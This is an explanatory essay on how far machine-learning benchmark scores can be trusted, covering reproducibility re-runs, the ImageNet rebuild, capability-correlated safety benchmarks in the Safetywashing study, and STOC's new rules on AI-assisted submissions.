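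Another method, SpectralCF, found 50% more of the relevant items than the best simple method on the test data its designers had published. But popular items were far more common in that test set than a random split would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF did worse than every simple method, including listing the most popular items. The researchers asked its designers about the test set and got no explanation.

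One method, Mult-VAE, did beat the simplest baselines, by 10–20%, and it beat a carefully tuned linear model by up to 5% on some metrics. But on the metric for which the researchers had tuned both models, the scores were almost equal (0.3756 and 0.3745). A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

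Metric learning, where "metric" has its mathematical sense of a distance, trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together and pictures of different things far apart. This is useful for image search and face recognition. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) noted that papers from the preceding four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, and concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

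Part of the apparent gain came from better starting networks. A widely cited 2017 paper used the network ResNet50, while competing methods used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already found a correct match for 48.7% of the pictures in a bird photo dataset and GoogleNet for only 41.1%, so the paper's method started 7.6 points ahead. The code for a 2019 paper contained another advantage, a training choice worth about 2 points that the paper didn't mention.

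Most of the papers also chose their settings by checking accuracy on the test set, which partly selects for luck and inflates the reported scores. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and training procedure and tuned the settings without the test set, most methods performed about equally well. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses their comparison as a warning, because even the original baseline, properly tuned, roughly matched its successors.

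One popular metric compares the groups a network forms with the correct ones. It was hardly usable on some data because it tends to be high when there are many groups. On a set of product photographs with about 20,000 groups, untrained networks with random weights scored between 73 and 81 out of 100.

The criticism changed some later work. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) includes an extra experiment that follows Musgrave and colleagues in choosing settings without feedback from the test set.

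### Rebuilding ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that a decade of competition over benchmark scores achieved more than these re-runs might suggest. Researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so the winning models might have been the ones that happened to suit those pictures. To test this, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They took them from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and had crowdworkers check them under nearly the same instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark.

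Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the order hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The researchers split the drop in a model's accuracy into three parts. Let $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ be its accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy on the much larger populations of pictures that the two sets represent. Then

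$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from fitting the old test set too closely, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error is at most about one point either way, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

Recent models lost slightly less than older ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same pictures. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. They couldn't rule out that overfitting had raised every model's score by the same amount, but that would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

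A simple model of difficulty shows how accuracy can fall so far without changing the order. Suppose model $j$ has skill $s_j$, the difficulty of the pictures is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$ for a picture of difficulty $\tau$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's expected accuracy is then

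$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, models with skills of 1.2 and 0.5 score 80.2% and 63.8%. If $\mu$ rises to 0.5, they score 69.0% and 50.0%, and the better model's lead grows from 16.4 points to 19.0.

Accuracy was also very sensitive to how the researchers chose the pictures. When they used only the pictures that crowdworkers had most often matched to the label, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. With a selection closer to the original, it was 11.8 points lower, although all the pictures had correct labels. An ImageNet score of 83% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of photographs a model can recognise, but a good guide to whether that model is better than one that scores 74%.

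The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine. He argues that rankings can guide research even where the scores are poor measures. Salaudeen presents evidence for this from joint work with Hardt in *What Benchmarks Really Measure*. They built a data set called ImageNot from web pictures, using none of ImageNet's categories and having software assign some of the labels. Successive network designs, from AlexNet to much newer ones, ranked in the same order on both data sets, and their improvements over AlexNet were similar in size.

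Benchmark rankings are less reliable for narrow wins over the previous best, which are what usually get a paper published. On Recht and colleagues' new test, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, because only 0.4 points had separated them. The order was reliable for models several points apart, but gaps that large often took years of work to achieve.

Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new pictures, so their result concerns finished systems rather than the ideas behind them. Musgrave and colleagues kept the same data sets but changed how the models were trained. A metric-learning system that started from ResNet50 might well have stayed ahead on new photographs of birds, but its paper would still have been wrong about why it was ahead.

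### Rankings of language models

In the ImageNet contests, researchers could train different designs on the same pictures and learn which worked better. Language-model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret. A higher rank may come from a better design, more computing power, better data, or practice on tasks like those in the test. Salaudeen argues that these rankings are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know enough about the models to conclude anything about the methods.

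The last of these causes, practice, is known as training on the test task. It differs from contamination because a model can benefit from training on thousands of similar questions without having seen any from the test. Salaudeen points to two papers by Hardt and others. One argues that training on the test task confounds comparisons between models, and the other argues that rankings on different benchmarks agree better if every model gets the same task training before the test.

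In an invented example, model A scores 70% on an exam benchmark and model B scores 64%, but A's developer had trained it on many exam questions. After both models train on the same practice set, A scores 71% and B scores 75%. Someone who wants to use a model as it is should choose A. A researcher who wants to know which developer had the better general method should look more closely at B. Both rankings are correct, but a public leaderboard usually gives only the first. Outsiders can't easily produce the second if a developer doesn't let them train its model.

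The argument from ImageNet applies better to capabilities than to safety. The simple model above assumes that each system has one level of skill, which is roughly how language models behave on capability benchmarks. But the study of 56 benchmarks found that two safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently, so safety researchers who follow different benchmarks may pursue different methods.

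### Ideas that score badly at first

Even a perfectly reliable ranking can harm research if the field drops every idea that ranks low. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax". In biology, exaptation occurs when a trait that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. Some bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. They could take on their new role only because they had survived in the old one. Lotfi and colleagues argue that ideas must also survive until somebody finds a use for them.

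Early benchmark scores and attention have often been poor guides to which AI research would matter later. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. The long short-term memory network, published in 1997, attracted few citations for about a decade before it was used in voice assistants. The core of backpropagation, the method for training nearly all neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical errors, unrelated to AI. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks became one of the most cited in machine learning, although the researchers did not claim that their pictures were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference.

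New approaches are at a practical disadvantage because they have to match, almost immediately, established methods that have years of tuning, software and suitable hardware behind them. This is consistent with the re-run studies, in which the old methods were the neglected ones, because those studies mostly compared new variants with simple, low-compute methods that researchers had not tuned. A truly different approach has to compete with the methods that most of the field is working to improve.

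The argument's weakness is that all its examples eventually succeeded. Nobody knows how many lost ideas would have become valuable, or how many low-scoring ideas deserved to disappear. Lotfi and colleagues accept that they can't observe the loss and compare it to biodiversity, which people protect without knowing which species will matter. That is a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much to pay for it.

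Benchmarks can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. Neural networks returned to favour in 2012 because they won at ImageNet, and a committee of experts relying on judgement alone might have taken longer to accept them. Neural translation systems existed in the 1990s but needed later hardware and data to work well, so their low scores at the time may have been fair. Lotfi and colleagues themselves want to keep benchmarks. They suggest that conferences rank papers separately by novelty and by performance, accept the best of each, and choose partly at random between papers of nearly equal merit.

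They are most worried about safety research, because people disagree about what it means for a system to be safe, interpretable or aligned with human values. Whether a photograph contains a bird, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is judging the system. If researchers settle on a metric before they have worked out the goal, they may drop the ideas that would have clarified that goal.

### Safety scores and general capability

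Models may score higher on some safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable, a possibility that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing*. If that is the case, a developer could train a larger model, get a higher safety score, and present the gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score, using 12 benchmarks that included MMLU and GSM8K. Let $B$ be a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, rescaled so that each column has mean 0 and variance 1. They found the set of weights $w$, one for each benchmark, that spreads the models' weighted totals out as much as possible:

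$$w = \underset{\lVert w \rVert = 1}{\mathrm{argmax}} \ \mathrm{Var}(Bw), \qquad c = Bw.$$

The vector $c$ holds the capability scores. Among 26 chat models, these scores accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between $c$ and each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number meant less safety. They also calculated the same correlations using training compute instead of $c$, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it.

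Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' capability. These benchmarks included MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena, both of which researchers had used to assess alignment with human preferences.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |

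For comparison, the researchers report that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, and they conclude that the two alignment tests are very similar to capability benchmarks. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single benchmark. Since the capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is much lower. With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 also has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Arena ratings evidently reflect something besides capability, but the customised Llama 4 showed that this may be style rather than safety.

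The general finding has held up in newer data, since Desai and colleagues saw the same pattern in several kinds of safety test.

The implications for safety research are less clear. A model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it is more capable is safer to use, and someone choosing a medical chatbot doesn't need to care why its error rate fell. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems cause fewer accidents of this kind, but they want safety researchers to work on improvements that wouldn't come anyway from building larger models.

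A correlation across models can't show that capability caused the higher safety scores. The companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, in which case capability and safety scores would rise together even if the safety training alone improved safety. A developer can separate the two causes by training the same model with and without a safety method and comparing the results.

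Defenders of alignment research could also reply that the study's criticism applies to the tests rather than the research. Ren and colleagues discuss the argument that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not. Ratings of ordinary conversations would hardly detect this, however well they correlate with other measures. The researchers distrust such arguments as a guide to what to study, but they accept that if dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

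The researchers recommend that makers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores on their benchmarks correlate with models' capability. This would help readers spot tests that measure little beyond capability. But a low correlation isn't a sign of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, since scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero.

Anyone who claims progress on safety should at least compare the result with what capability alone would predict. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with 4 more points on a safety test. If a new model is 2 points more capable than the last and scores 10 points higher on the safety test, capability alone would predict 8 of those points. Only the other 2 are possible evidence of a better safety method, and even those could be due to chance.

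### Counting papers

Universities often judge researchers by a cruder measure, the number of papers they have published. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a theorist and former department chair, repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count" and adds that computer scientists count papers too. He thinks this encouraged young researchers to publish the smallest result that a conference would accept. Still, proving a theorem and writing it up took time and some understanding of the problem, so a hiring committee could learn something about a researcher from the count. AI can now do much of both tasks, which makes the count weaker evidence of a researcher's ability.

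The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them, and so couldn't answer questions about their work at the conference. The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions. STOC's previous two meetings had about 800 each, but submissions to two other theory conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

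STOC now allows each author at most five submissions. It publishes every submission under its authors' names, partly so that authors will submit finished work they are willing to defend. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules, and STOC lists 1,665. The limit restrains prolific authors, but it can't stop growth from more people submitting.

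Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or 7 hours for each of the 99 committee members. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and a speaker could rehearse an explanation without understanding it. Viewers can't question the speaker in a recording, so it is weaker evidence of understanding than a live talk. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and they won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

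A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change to hiring. Fortnow quotes their statement, which asks committees to consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones of the candidate's choice. A fourth recent paper would then not directly help a candidate. But somebody who produced 30 papers with AI could still submit the best three, just as a developer can publish the best result from many private tests. The statement therefore also asks committees to examine more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand the work, for example through a blackboard talk.

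Fortnow tried something like this as a department chair when he asked each applicant to upload a single paper, but he isn't sure that his colleagues always read it. The other evidence about applicants is also getting worse. Recommendation letters in computer science were already as positive as their writers could honestly make them, and many now seem to be written by AI. If committees start to rely on statements about how much AI an author used, Fortnow expects authors to word those statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly. He suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their own research, though he suspects that departments would be uneasy about letting AI do this.
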